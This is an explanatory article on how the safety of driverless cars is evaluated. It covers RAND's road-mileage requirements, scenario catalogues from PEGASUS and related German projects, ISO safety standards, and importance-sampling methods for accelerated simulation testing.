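# Simulation, scenario libraries and accelerated evaluation as substitutes for road mileage in testing driverless cars

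## How many miles a safety claim needs

A driverless car steers, brakes and responds to traffic with no human supervising it, using hardware and software that together are called an automated driving system (ADS). Before a company carries passengers in such cars, it has to give regulators and the public some reason to think they are safe. The usual test is whether the ADS has fewer crashes, injuries and deaths per mile than human drivers do.

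Human drivers cause so few deaths per mile that counting deaths in real traffic is a slow way to measure how safe driverless cars are. In the United States, 32,719 people died in motor vehicle crashes in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A small test fleet can run for years without a death and still provide very little evidence about its death rate. Developers have therefore looked for faster evidence from simulation, libraries of test scenarios and statistical methods that concentrate testing on dangerous moments. How far such evidence can replace road miles is disputed, especially for situations that nobody thought to test.

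### Miles without a death

The smallest useful mileage follows from a short derivation. Suppose that an ADS has a fixed probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles safely is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. If that chance is only 5%, a clean record over n miles would be a surprise for a fleet with failure rate F. A tester who sees the clean record can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below F. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny, gives

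miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

Driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. That distance is about 3 divided by the death rate, and the 3 comes from the 95% confidence level.

The required mileage depends on the confidence level. The same formula gives about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes accept for individual components, and about 422 million at 99%. These figures assume no deaths during the test. A single death raises the 95% requirement to roughly 435 million miles.

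### RAND's three questions

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. They posed three questions about mileage, answered each for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes, and converted the miles into years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

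| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show, with no failures, that the rate is at most the human one | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
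| To show a rate 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Estimating a failure rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit, because an estimate needs failures to count. The relative uncertainty of a count shrinks only with the square root of the number counted, so a precision of 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Comparison with human drivers is harder still. If a fleet is 20% better, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it, known as 80% power, would take 11 billion miles.

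Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before launch. The injury figure of 3.9 million miles may be manageable, but it assumes a car that never injures anyone. Google's fleet of 55 cars had by then covered about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes, two of which involved an injury. Kalra and Paddock also warned that it might be impossible to establish safety before public use even with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies added, so they recommended rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. They repeated the 275 million and 8.8 billion mile figures in a peer-reviewed journal later that year.

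Press accounts often misreport the larger numbers. Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?*, for instance, gives hundreds of billions of kilometres as the general requirement. Totals that large apply to detecting small differences in safety. The largest that Kalra and Paddock quote, 215 billion miles, is the distance needed to detect a fleet only 5% better than human drivers. RAND's own key findings make this mistake easy, because they put hundreds of millions and "sometimes hundreds of billions" of miles in the same sentence.

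The estimates in years are less meaningful than those in miles because they depend on the size of the fleet. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list, called the 400-year figure silly because Tesla alone sells more than a million cars a year. The contributor has a point, since on RAND's driving schedule 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks and 8.8 billion in about four years. But a company that runs 10,000 driverless cars on public roads has in effect launched, and RAND was asking about evidence before launch.

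In other respects the RAND figures are, if anything, too low. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. During a test that takes years, the rate that driverless cars must beat may fall further, which would increase the miles needed.

### The German motorway estimate

An earlier estimate by German engineers also came to billions of kilometres, but from different assumptions. Police in Germany recorded 3,375 fatal accidents in 2012 over 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one for every 210 million kilometres. The engineers treated fatal accidents as independent random events and allowed a 5% risk of passing a car that is less safe than human traffic. They also required that a good car have a reasonable chance of passing, a condition missing from the failure-free formula. An ADS as safe as human drivers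 would complete the failure-free test only one time in twenty, and an ADS would need to be about 4.3 times safer than human drivers to have an even chance.

A car about twice as safe as human traffic needs a test about ten times as long as the average distance between fatal accidents in human traffic to have an even chance of passing. Across all German roads, that is 2.1 billion kilometres, with about five fatal accidents expected during the test. On motorways, where fatal accidents are 662 million kilometres apart on average, it is 6.62 billion kilometres, or 4.1 billion miles. Easier driving therefore requires a longer test, which is a problem for an industry that would naturally start with easy roads.

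### What a software change does to old miles

Both calculations assume a single car whose failure rate never changes. But developers revise their software all the time, often to fix problems found in test drives. Miles driven with the old version are evidence about that version's failure rate. They are evidence about the new version only if the revision did not make anything worse, which the old mileage cannot show.

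Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, receives a major update and drives another 25 million, again without a death. The combined miles meet the 275 million target, but the new version's 25 million support only a ceiling of about 12 deaths per 100 million miles, eleven times the human rate. Some of the old miles should probably still count after a small repair, but not all of them after a rewrite of the planning software. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list software updates among the reasons a constant failure rate may not hold, though they still consider it a useful approximation. Some statistical models extrapolate from a trend of falling failures across versions, but Zhao and colleagues warn against trusting these in advance, especially for very reliable software, and add that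 even a generally accurate model can occasionally be badly wrong.

### Scenarios, and how often they occur

An automated driving system (ADS) has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. RAND's benchmark covered all American driving, including motorcycles and heavy trucks, so it fits a car that can go anywhere. For an ADS confined to motorways in dry weather, the right comparison is with people driving in those conditions.

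Within an ODD, engineers divide traffic into scenarios and describe each one at several levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed the three levels now in general use. One example is a vehicle cutting in ahead of another (the numbers are only illustrative).

- The functional scenario is a description in words: on a motorway, a car in the next lane moves into the lane of the car under test, just ahead of it.
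- The logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges: the tested car travels at 60 to 130 km/h, the other car is up to 40 km/h slower, the gap between them is 5 to 60 metres, and the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds.
- The concrete scenario gives each parameter one value: 110 km/h, 20 km/h slower, 18 metres, 3 seconds. If neither car brakes or speeds up, they touch a little over three seconds after the gap is measured.

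Some writers insert an "abstract" level between the first two, which puts the verbal description into machine-readable form. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of motorway scenarios taken from recorded traffic, points out that a concrete scenario still leaves open what the tested car will do, and therefore how the encounter ends. An engineer turns a concrete scenario into a test case by adding criteria for passing and failing.

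The number of concrete scenarios in one logical scenario depends on how finely the tester divides the ranges. Ten steps for each of the four parameters above make 10,000 cases. Adding road friction and the width of the other vehicle, also in ten steps each, brings the total to a million, all of them cut-ins. Running every combination for a whole ODD is impossible, so someone has to choose which ones to run.

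That choice matters because some cut-ins are more common than others. The exposure distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, describes how often each scenario and parameter value occurs in real driving. Zhao and colleagues use it to define the probability of failure per scenario as the combined frequency of all the concrete scenarios in which the ADS fails. Ordinary driving samples from this distribution automatically, but a scenario test does not. If an ADS fails 3% of the cut-ins in a library, estimating its rate of harm on the road also requires knowing how often those particular cut-ins occur in traffic.

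Developers who ignore exposure can also end up repairing the wrong faults. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Developers could find and fix many such faults without making the product much safer.

### Known and unknown hazards

Exposure figures help only with scenarios that someone has listed. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with the others. It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a sensor works as built but cannot detect an object in low sun, or when planning software wrongly predicts what another driver is about to do. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and faulty code.

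ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous for the system. A gentle cut-in with a 60-metre gap is known and not hazardous. The same manoeuvre at 8 metres on a wet road may be known and hazardous, and engineers can test it, improve the system or restrict the ODD. The car drives through unknown scenarios that are not hazardous without anyone noticing. Unknown hazardous scenarios form Area 3 in ISO's draft of the standard. An example might be a cut-in by a transporter carrying a car that faces backwards, whose headlamps the software mistakes for oncoming traffic, although any such scenario becomes known once someone writes it down.

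The dispute is about unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard has separate clauses for the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and a library can help with the known ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that even complete coverage of a chosen set of scenarios leaves the overall chance of a crash unknown, because coverage measures which cases the testers have tried and does not translate directly into a rate of harm. The standard does not settle the mileage question either, since one of ISO's examples of an acceptance criterion is a tolerable risk of one accident in a given number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics.

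There are five main positions on how to meet such a criterion without first driving billions of miles. Builders of scenario catalogues, such as the German research project PEGASUS, hold that systematic coverage of the situations in an ODD can provide most of the argument for release. Proponents of accelerated evaluation would test dangerous encounters far more often than they occur and then weight the results to recover the real-world rate, a technique called importance sampling. Developers with large archives of recorded driving prefer to test new software by rerunning those drives. Defenders of real mileage reply that only public roads produce situations, including surprises, in their true proportions, and that commercial fleets are now far larger than RAND's hundred cars. Finally, those who doubt that any single kind of evidence will suffice would combine partial evidence into a safety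 case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and keep checking it against the fleet's record after launch.

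## The case for covering a catalogue of scenarios

Most motorway driving consists of keeping to a lane and following the car in front. An ADS that has done this safely for a million kilometres will probably manage another million, but its record is weak evidence of how it will respond when a lorry pulls out in front of it. Supporters of scenario catalogues would therefore test the difficult encounters directly. Accident investigators have long sorted crashes into recurring types, and the situations that lead up to them also recur, such as a car cutting in, the car ahead braking hard, or a traffic jam beginning just beyond a bend. Engineers can list these situations, describe each one with a few parameters, and test the dangerous values as often as they like.

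Counting miles looks impractical by comparison. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Steininger (2019) gives a test distance of 6.14 billion kilometres for German motorways, close to the earlier German estimate. Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues add in *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles* that a change to the software would mean repeating the whole test. A catalogue must also be rerun, but a simulator can do that in days and test the old and new versions in exactly the same encounters.

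A catalogue may leave something out. Pütz and colleagues accept that approval depends heavily on showing that the catalogue is complete, but argue that it makes more sense to check this as part of a systematic method than to try to prove it by distance driven. They are right that a fleet meets only the situations that its roads happen to contain. But a long clean record on the road is also evidence that the harm from unlisted situations is limited, which a clean run through the catalogue cannot provide.

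### PEGASUS and the Highway Chauffeur

The German research project PEGASUS, which ran from January 2016 to June 2019, turned the catalogue idea into a working procedure. The partners wanted to know how well an automated car has to perform and how to verify that it does so consistently. There were 17 of them, including the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD, several simulation firms and the German Aerospace Center. According to PEGASUS, the budget was about €34.5 million, including €16.3 million in public subsidies.

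They tried the procedure on the Highway Chauffeur, a function that drives at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads, follows traffic through stop-and-go jams, changes lanes and brakes to avoid collisions. The driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car asks. This is Level 3 on the driving automation scale of the engineering society SAE. The project's presentations separately list roadworks, extreme weather and leaving the motorway, apparently as exclusions.

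A motorway is a sensible place to begin, since it has no oncoming traffic or ordinary junctions, but the range of situations is still large. Speh, Brade and colleagues (2019) contrast the Highway Chauffeur with a blind-spot assistant in *PEGASUS*, Bosch's final report on its part in the project. A blind-spot assistant has to deal with only a few situations, whereas anything that can happen on a motorway is a possible test for the Highway Chauffeur.

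### Six layers

PEGASUS described each situation in layers, so that engineers could change one part and keep the rest:

- Layer 1 is the road itself, with its lanes, markings and curves.
- Layer 2 is the traffic infrastructure, such as barriers, signs and traffic lights.
- Layer 3 holds temporary changes to the road and its infrastructure, such as roadworks and traffic cones.
- Layer 4 contains everything that can move, above all other vehicles, and how it moves.
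- Layer 5 is the environment, including rain and its effect on grip.
- Layer 6 is digital information, such as detailed maps and radio messages between vehicles.

A cut-in belongs to layer 4. Engineers can move it to a tight bend, narrow the lanes for roadworks, add heavy rain or remove the map without rewriting the encounter. But the layers affect one another. Rain reduces grip and also changes how other people drive, so changing one parameter can alter a test in two ways, as Speh and colleagues note.

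### Working backwards from the collision

The layers give engineers a structure for describing scenarios, but engineers still need to decide which encounters belong in layer 4. PEGASUS worked backwards from a possible collision. The tested car drives straight ahead at constant speed, and another object, called the challenger, will collide with it unless the tested car brakes or steers. The challenger is usually a vehicle but can be a piece of lost cargo, and it need not be at fault. It can hit the front, side or rear of the tested car, and it can start from any of eight positions around it.

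For a collision at the front, the eight positions reduce to three cases. The challenger may start directly ahead, like a slower car in the same lane, or ahead and to one side, like a slower car that cuts in. If it starts anywhere else, it must first pass the tested car, like a motorcycle that overtakes and swerves in too early. The engineers assumed that all these overtaking routes run through a single position, so one case covers them. They treated side and rear collisions in the same way. The resulting base scenarios can be matched to the crash types in accident statistics, which give some idea of how often each scenario leads to harm and how serious the harm is.

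A base scenario includes other vehicles only if they make it harder or help to explain it. A car close behind the tested car makes hard braking risky, and a van may hide the challenger until late. A slow lorry may force the challenger to pull out, so an ADS that tracks the lorry gets an early warning. Describing these vehicles by their roles limits the number of parameters. In one example from Speh and colleagues, a motorcyclist cuts in aggressively while another vehicle follows the tested car. The Highway Chauffeur should brake early and gently, and perhaps move towards the edge of its lane to give the motorcycle room.

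This derivation is better than brainstorming because geometry limits the ways two objects on a motorway can collide, so the list is short and a gap in it would be fairly easy to see. But it leaves out single-vehicle crashes, such as a skid on a bend. Lane changes by the tested car also needed further work.

A more serious limit is that the geometry covers how an object can hit the car, while many ADS failures come from misidentifying the object. For example, the software may mistake a transporter's backward-facing load for oncoming traffic, but the catalogue classes the transporter as an ordinary cut-in. An engineer could run thousands of cut-ins with different speeds and gaps and never include that load, because no parameter describes it.

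### From recordings to a safety statement

The base scenarios need realistic numbers. PEGASUS took these from test drives, studies of ordinary drivers, accident databases, driving simulators, traffic simulations and expert knowledge. The recorded cars did not have to be automated, because an ADS must handle the same everyday traffic. Simulator studies added problems that automation creates, such as drivers being unsure whether they or the car are in control.

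Pütz and colleagues describe how the project turned recordings into tests. The owner of each recording converts it into a common format with the same signal names and coordinates. Software checks the format and calculates quantities that the sensors did not record, such as the time left before a collision. It then estimates how likely each known type of scenario is at each moment of the drive. Where a cut-in is likely, for example, the software extracts that stretch as a snippet.

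The software groups similar snippets into a logical scenario. The speeds, gaps and other values in those snippets supply the scenario's parameter ranges and show how common each value is. The database then stores test specifications along with data on exposure, the severity of the possible harm, and how well a human driver could control the situation.

Before a tester can use a recording, the software also has to convert the other cars' measured distances from the recording car into paths over the ground. If a simulator kept those distances fixed, a car that cut in 10 metres ahead would stay 10 metres ahead however hard the ADS braked. Using paths over the ground allows the actions of the ADS to change the outcome.

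This chain is good at finding more examples of known types and measuring how they vary, but it is less suited to finding new types. An odd event that resembles nothing on the list would presumably produce no snippet, unless someone looked through the material the software had not selected.

Testing then takes place in three settings. Simulation covers all the logical scenarios, and software automatically varies their parameters to find collisions and the boundary between safe and unsafe values. Engineers repeat selected scenarios and the critical cases on a proving ground, where they can compare the results with a simulation of the same manoeuvre. The partners used automated cars there to play the surrounding traffic, and a soft dummy car for manoeuvres that might end in a collision. On public roads, engineers choose the route, the weather and the time of day, but not the situations the car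 encounters.

PEGASUS therefore still included road driving, but for a different purpose from RAND's. The driving was mainly meant to find "surprises", which the engineers would add to the database.

The last step turns test results into evidence for a safety statement. PEGASUS judged each test case in four stages and combined the results. In one of Steininger's examples, a case fails two stages but passes overall because the stages have different roles in the verdict. The number of passed tests therefore means little without the rules for combining the results. Steininger also says that better knowledge of exposure would strengthen the argument.

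### Counting the tests in one cut-in

The worked example below shows how engineers try to reduce the number of tests in a logical scenario. Speh and colleagues describe a cut-in by the tested car's speed and lane position, the lane's width and curvature, and the other vehicles' distance, relative speed and acceleration. The example keeps five parameters, with illustrative ranges.

| Parameter | Range | Step |
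|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 85 to 130 km/h | 5 km/h |
| How much slower the other car is | 4 to 40 km/h | 4 km/h |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 6 to 60 m | 6 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 6.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Braking by the other car once in the lane | 0 to 4.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |

Each of the five parameters has ten values, so the full grid has 100,000 tests. If each test lasts 30 seconds, one computer running in real time needs about five weeks, and a large group of computers could finish overnight. A proving ground that ran one test every ten minutes, day and night, would need almost two years.

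Steininger's example of a car approaching a traffic jam has ten parameters, including the radius of the bend, the rainfall and the size of the raindrops. Testing every combination of ten values for each parameter would take ten billion tests.

Engineers can cut the number of tests by running only critical cases. They often judge how critical a case is by its time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The grid has 100 combinations of gap and speed difference, and in 25 of them the time to collision is under 3 seconds. Keeping only those leaves 25,000 tests. With a limit of 2 seconds, 15,000 remain.

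The choice of limit therefore determines whether 10,000 tests are included. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues list such thresholds among the choices that need their own evidence in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). They also warn that simple measures like time to collision account for very few parameters.

In one case from the grid, a car cuts in 18 metres ahead of the tested car and is only 4 km/h slower. The time to collision is 16 seconds, so the filter discards the case. But if the other car then brakes at 4.5 m/s², a tested car that does not react will hit it 2.6 seconds later. Neurohr and colleagues recommend using several measures together, since one measure is unlikely to capture every kind of danger.

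Exposure data can also reduce the grid. Suppose recordings show that drivers hardly ever brake harder than 2 m/s² just after cutting in. Dropping the higher values halves the remaining 25,000 tests to 12,500, but it again removes the hard-braking case from the last paragraph. Neurohr and colleagues point out that such selection assumes common scenarios matter more to the safety argument, although an unlikely combination may be the critical one. Using exposure to decide how much a failure should count is safer than using it to decide which tests to skip.

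Weighting the scenarios by frequency is difficult because their parameters can be correlated. Suppose that 1% of cut-ins leave a gap of less than 12 metres and 1% involve a speed difference of more than 30 km/h. If the two were independent, both would occur in one in 10,000 cut-ins. If some drivers tend to do both, the combination could be many times more common. Testers therefore need the joint frequency of the values, which takes far more data to estimate than their separate frequencies. Any grid of values they choose will also leave the values between its points untested.

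### What PEGASUS left open

PEGASUS delivered a method for assessing Level 3 functions and example tools, including a scenario database and computer models of radar and camera sensors, but no way to calculate how safe a car is. Steininger said that valid statistical proof of safety is impossible before a car goes on sale, and that manufacturers would have to keep monitoring and improving the car afterwards.

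PEGASUS set out to establish, among other things, how to ensure that testing was complete. Speh and colleagues report that the project could not guarantee that its scenarios were complete, or determine the probability of a concrete scenario. Without that guarantee and those probabilities, nobody can convert test results into accidents per kilometre and compare them with human accident figures. This is Bosch's account, and other partners may not share it, but it comes from engineers who worked on the method for more than three years and had good reason to want it to succeed.

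Their analysis of accident rates explains part of the difficulty. In simplified form, it is

accident rate = rate of potentially critical situations × share that become critical × share of critical situations that end in an accident

Tests of single encounters such as cut-ins mainly help with the last factor. The other two depend on how the ADS drives beforehand. An ADS that keeps a large distance from the car ahead, as the rules require, will probably attract more cut-ins than human drivers do. If it had three times as many critical cut-ins as a human driver but was half as likely to crash in each, it would still have one and a half times as many cut-in accidents. Exposure figures from human traffic would not include this increase. Human drivers also defuse many situations by looking ahead, but nobody knows how many because nothing then happens.

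Criticality measures pick out situations that look dangerous in the recording, so they also miss some that are harmless until the ADS makes a mistake. For example, a shadow on an empty road might make the car brake hard. Speh and colleagues conclude that criticality measures cannot be used to find such risks in advance. The database can help engineers describe a trigger once they know about it, but it will reveal an unknown one only by chance.

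Neurohr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a more general analysis. Experts cannot guarantee that their lists are complete, and recorded data help only if they contain traces of the relevant events. Even a complete list can become incomplete as new vehicles and traffic rules appear, or as people learn to behave differently around automated cars.

A complete classification does not by itself reduce the amount of testing. An engineer could make any catalogue complete by adding a category called "everything else". The reduction comes from leaving categories out or testing a few examples in place of many, and each such decision needs its own justification.

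### VVM and SET Level

Two German projects extended this work and divided it between them (Mosebach, 2022, *From safety argumentation to an assurance framework*). Verification and Validation Methods (VVM, 2019–2023) worked on the safety argument, while SET Level (2019–2022) built an open architecture for simulation and testing. VVM dealt with Levels 4 and 5, at which the car no longer relies on a person to take over, and its scenario database was to include intersections and roundabouts as well as motorways.

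VVM separated the behaviour that society requires of the car, the behaviour that engineers specify, and the behaviour that the finished car shows in traffic. If an automated car pulls out too close to a cyclist at a roundabout, the engineers may have set too small a safety margin, or the car may have failed to keep to a sound one. The first fault calls for a new specification and the second for a repair. A catalogue that records only a failed test does not show which fault occurred. VVM also separated scenarios that testers can control from those that they can only encounter in real traffic, so it did not expect the catalogue to cover everything.

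In the SET Level project, engineers could use simulation to identify critical traffic situations, tune the driving software, test components or whole vehicles against a catalogue of scenarios, and eventually support a decision on release. The project relied on shared standards so that one company's sensor model could work with another's traffic simulation.

In October 2022, Mosebach's list of topics for further cooperation still included the definition of "safe" and an accepted way to quantify risk. PEGASUS had begun with much the same question almost seven years earlier.

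### The competent and careful driver

ISO 34502 (2022), an international standard for evaluating automated driving with scenarios, uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark for how well an ADS must drive. The ADS should avoid any reasonably foreseeable collision that such a driver could prevent. The standard groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty comes from other traffic, the limits of perception, or the control of the vehicle, for example on a slippery road.

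The cut-in grid shows what this benchmark does. Suppose that a careful driver needs one second to start braking and then slows by 6 m/s². If the other car does not brake, the driver avoids a collision when the gap is larger than

closing speed × reaction time + closing speed² / (2 × braking)

That is 8.1 metres for a speed difference of 20 km/h and 21.4 metres for 40 km/h. Of the 25 combinations with a time to collision under 3 seconds, this driver avoids a collision in 12. An ADS that crashes in any of those 12 fails the test. A collision in the other 13 does not count against it, although a good ADS would still brake to soften the impact.

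Much depends on the reaction time assumed for the imaginary driver. Cutting it to half a second raises the number of avoidable combinations from 12 to 18, so an ADS running the same software might pass against the slower driver and fail against the faster one. An ADS can also react faster than a person and see in several directions at once, so it may prevent collisions that the benchmark counts as unavoidable.

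Foreseeability is a reasonable limit on what developers must cover in their catalogue, because no one can test for a situation that no one could have expected. But situations beyond that limit can still cause accidents. Any careful driver would recognise the transporter's load for what it is, so a collision with it is certainly preventable. Whether it is foreseeable depends on what engineers can reasonably be expected to imagine or find in their data.

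### Linking the libraries

Pooling what different organisations have recorded can make more situations foreseeable. A library from German motorways will contain few of the situations common on a ring road in Naples, and a carmaker's own recordings depend on where its test cars drive and what their sensors can detect. The European research projects SUNRISE, which ended in 2025, and SYNERGIES, which is still under way in 2026, have worked on connecting such libraries. In a federated system, each database stays with its owner, and a shared interface lets a tester search several databases for scenarios that fit a particular ODD. This suits companies that are willing to share test cases but not their raw recordings.

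Finding scenarios in several libraries is easier than combining their statistics. One library may measure the gap in a cut-in when the other car begins to move sideways, and another when its wheel crosses the lane marking, so the same manoeuvre would have two different gaps. Frequencies are even harder to combine. A library built from continuous driving can give the number of cut-ins per thousand kilometres, but one built from accident reports has no distance to divide by. Adding their counts together would make crashes look far more common than they are.

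Linking libraries strengthens the catalogue approach because it should reveal types of encounter that any one owner has missed, but it is less likely to reveal types that all the owners have missed for the same reason. If every library sorts its recordings by the same list of base scenarios, the transporter with the backward-facing car will be classed as an ordinary cut-in by all of them.

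## The case for oversampling danger and correcting for it

Linked libraries give a tester more encounters to run, but the tests still produce a list of passes and failures, which can't be compared with the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Supporters of accelerated evaluation want a rate that allows this comparison. They oversample dangerous encounters and weight the results to obtain a crash rate with an error bar, so a regulator can see how safe the ADS appears to be and how uncertain the estimate is.

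The weights come from the exposure distribution, so the tester can run hard braking after a cut-in thousands of times without exaggerating its importance.

### Weighting each crash

Let x stand for everything that varies from one encounter to the next, such as the gap and the speeds. Let f(x) be the exposure distribution, and let I(x) equal 1 if the ADS crashes in encounter x and 0 if it does not. The probability p of a crash per encounter is the average of I(x) over real traffic:

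p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx

In plain sampling, often known as crude Monte Carlo, the tester draws n encounters from f and divides the number of crashes by n. In importance sampling, the tester draws them from a different distribution g, the proposal distribution, in which dangerous encounters are more common. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the integral unchanged:

p = ∫ I(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × g(x) dx

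This is the average of I(x) × f(x) / g(x) over encounters drawn from g, so the tester can estimate p as

estimate = (1/n) × sum over all runs of I(x) × f(x) / g(x)

If gaps of 8 metres are 1,000 times more common in the test than on the road, a crash at that gap counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole study equals p.

This holds only if the support condition is met, meaning that the proposal gives some chance to every encounter in real traffic in which the ADS would crash. If the tester never draws a wet road, no weighting can account for the crashes that would have happened on wet roads. Since the tester does not know beforehand where the ADS will crash, it is safest to give every encounter some chance of appearing.

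### One crash in a million

A small example shows how much the method can save. Suppose a single number X describes the severity of an encounter and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that X exceeds t is e⁻ᵗ. If the ADS crashes whenever X is above 13.8, the crash probability is about one in a million.

With plain sampling, estimating the crash rate to within plus or minus 20% at 95% confidence requires about 96 crashes, as in RAND's calculation for deaths. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that means about 96 million runs.

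Now let the tester draw X from an exponential distribution with mean 13.8. About 37% of the runs end in a crash, and each crash has the weight

f(x) / g(x) = 13.8 × e^(−x + x/13.8)

A crash just above the threshold counts as about 0.00004 of a crash, and a crash at X = 20 counts about 300 times less, because such severe encounters are so much rarer in traffic. The number of runs needed for the same precision is

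n = 96 × (average of squared weighted outcomes / p² − 1)

where a weighted outcome is the crash weight, or zero if there was no crash. The bracket comes to about 18.5, so the tester needs roughly 1,800 runs. The acceleration factor, which is how many times fewer tests the method needs than plain sampling for the same precision, is about 54,000.

The method saves more runs as crashes become rarer. For a crash probability of one in a billion, plain sampling would need 96 billion runs, while an exponential proposal distribution with its mean at the new threshold would need about 2,700. This makes the method attractive for estimating deaths, where road mileage is least practical.

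The best possible proposal would draw only encounters that end in a crash, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have the same weight, the crash probability p, so a single run would give p exactly. Building this proposal requires already knowing p and which encounters make the ADS crash, so testers approximate it, often with the cross-entropy method, which improves the proposal in rounds.

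In the example, the tester starts with ordinary traffic and keeps the most severe 10% of runs, those with X above 2.3. Weighted by how often they occur in ordinary traffic, these runs have a mean of 3.3, which becomes the mean of the next proposal. The most severe 10% of that batch lie above 7.6 and, weighted the same way, move the mean to 8.6. The next batch contains many crashes, and the mean settles at 14.8. After three rounds, the result works as well as the value of 13.8 chosen by hand.

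### A second cause of crashes

Suppose the same ADS also sometimes brakes hard for a shadow and is hit by the car behind. This happens in five encounters per million, whatever the value of X, so the true crash rate is six per million. The tester does not know about this failure and changes only the distribution of X.

The expected number of shadow crashes in 1,800 runs is 0.009, so about 99% of studies this size contain none. Those studies report a crash rate of about one in a million, with an interval of plus or minus 20%, and their results give no sign that the true rate is six times higher.

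Shadow crashes can appear in the test, so the support condition holds and the estimate is still unbiased. In the roughly 1% of studies where a shadow crash occurs, the estimate averages more than 500 crashes per million, and these large overestimates balance the many underestimates. But a tester who runs only one study will probably get an underestimate.

With this proposal, the tester would need about 96 million runs to estimate the total rate to within 20%. Plain sampling would need 16 million, because crashes are now six times as common as in the original example. Concentrating on the wrong danger has made the test less efficient than ordinary driving. Yet a tester who had missed the shadows would still calculate an acceleration factor of 54,000, because the calculation bases the plain-sampling requirement on the study's own estimate of p. Missing crashes lowers that estimate and so raises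 the factor.

Defensive sampling, which draws a fixed share of the runs from ordinary traffic, is a partial remedy. If that share is one half, no weight can exceed 2, and the test never needs more than about twice as many runs as plain sampling. But a defensive study of 1,800 runs would still almost certainly miss the shadows. A tester who knew about them could oversample them too, and would then need only a few hundred runs. Oversampling is therefore very efficient for dangers that someone has identified, but it can be badly misleading about the rest.

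### Cut-ins in Ann Arbor

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to cut-ins. Its data came from a University of Michigan programme that recorded everyday driving around Ann Arbor. Cameras on 98 cars captured 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles over about 1.3 million miles. In some 173,600 of these, or about one every 7.6 miles, the recording car was closing on the vehicle that had moved in front of it.

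They described each of these cut-ins by the speed of the vehicle changing lanes, the gap, and the time to collision. After allowing for speed, they found that the gap had little effect on the time to collision, so they could multiply the separate frequencies without missing the kind of correlation that causes problems in scenario catalogues. This held for the data as a whole, but the crashes come from the most extreme cut-ins, and there are few recordings of those to check it against.

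The car under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The braking part imitated a 2011 Volvo V60, and Zhao, Lam and colleagues warned that it might not represent the real system well. They ran the cross-entropy search in batches of 100 simulated lane changes for conflicts, in which the car came too close to the other vehicle, and batches of 500 for crashes. For injuries, they multiplied each crash's weight by the probability of at least a moderate injury at that impact speed. This step, which has no equivalent in a list of passes, gives a severe crash more influence on the result than a light one.

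The accelerated tests covered 16.4 miles for conflicts, 4,020 for crashes and 2,530 for injuries. Ordinary driving would have needed about 45,000 miles for conflicts and 47 million each for crashes and injuries, which is roughly 2,800, 11,700 and 18,600 times as far. Zhao, Lam and colleagues summarise this range as 2,000 to 20,000 times.

Most of the saving for conflicts comes from skipping uneventful driving, which a scenario catalogue also does, rather than from importance sampling. The ordinary mileage includes the 7.6 miles between one closing lane change and the next, while the simulation covers only the lane changes. Importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes needed for the conflict estimate from 5,900 to 364, a factor of about 16. For crashes, the ordinary figure of 47 million miles corresponds to about 6.2 million lane changes. If the accelerated crash runs were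 about as short as the conflict runs, importance sampling reduced the number needed by a factor of roughly 70, and by more if they were longer.

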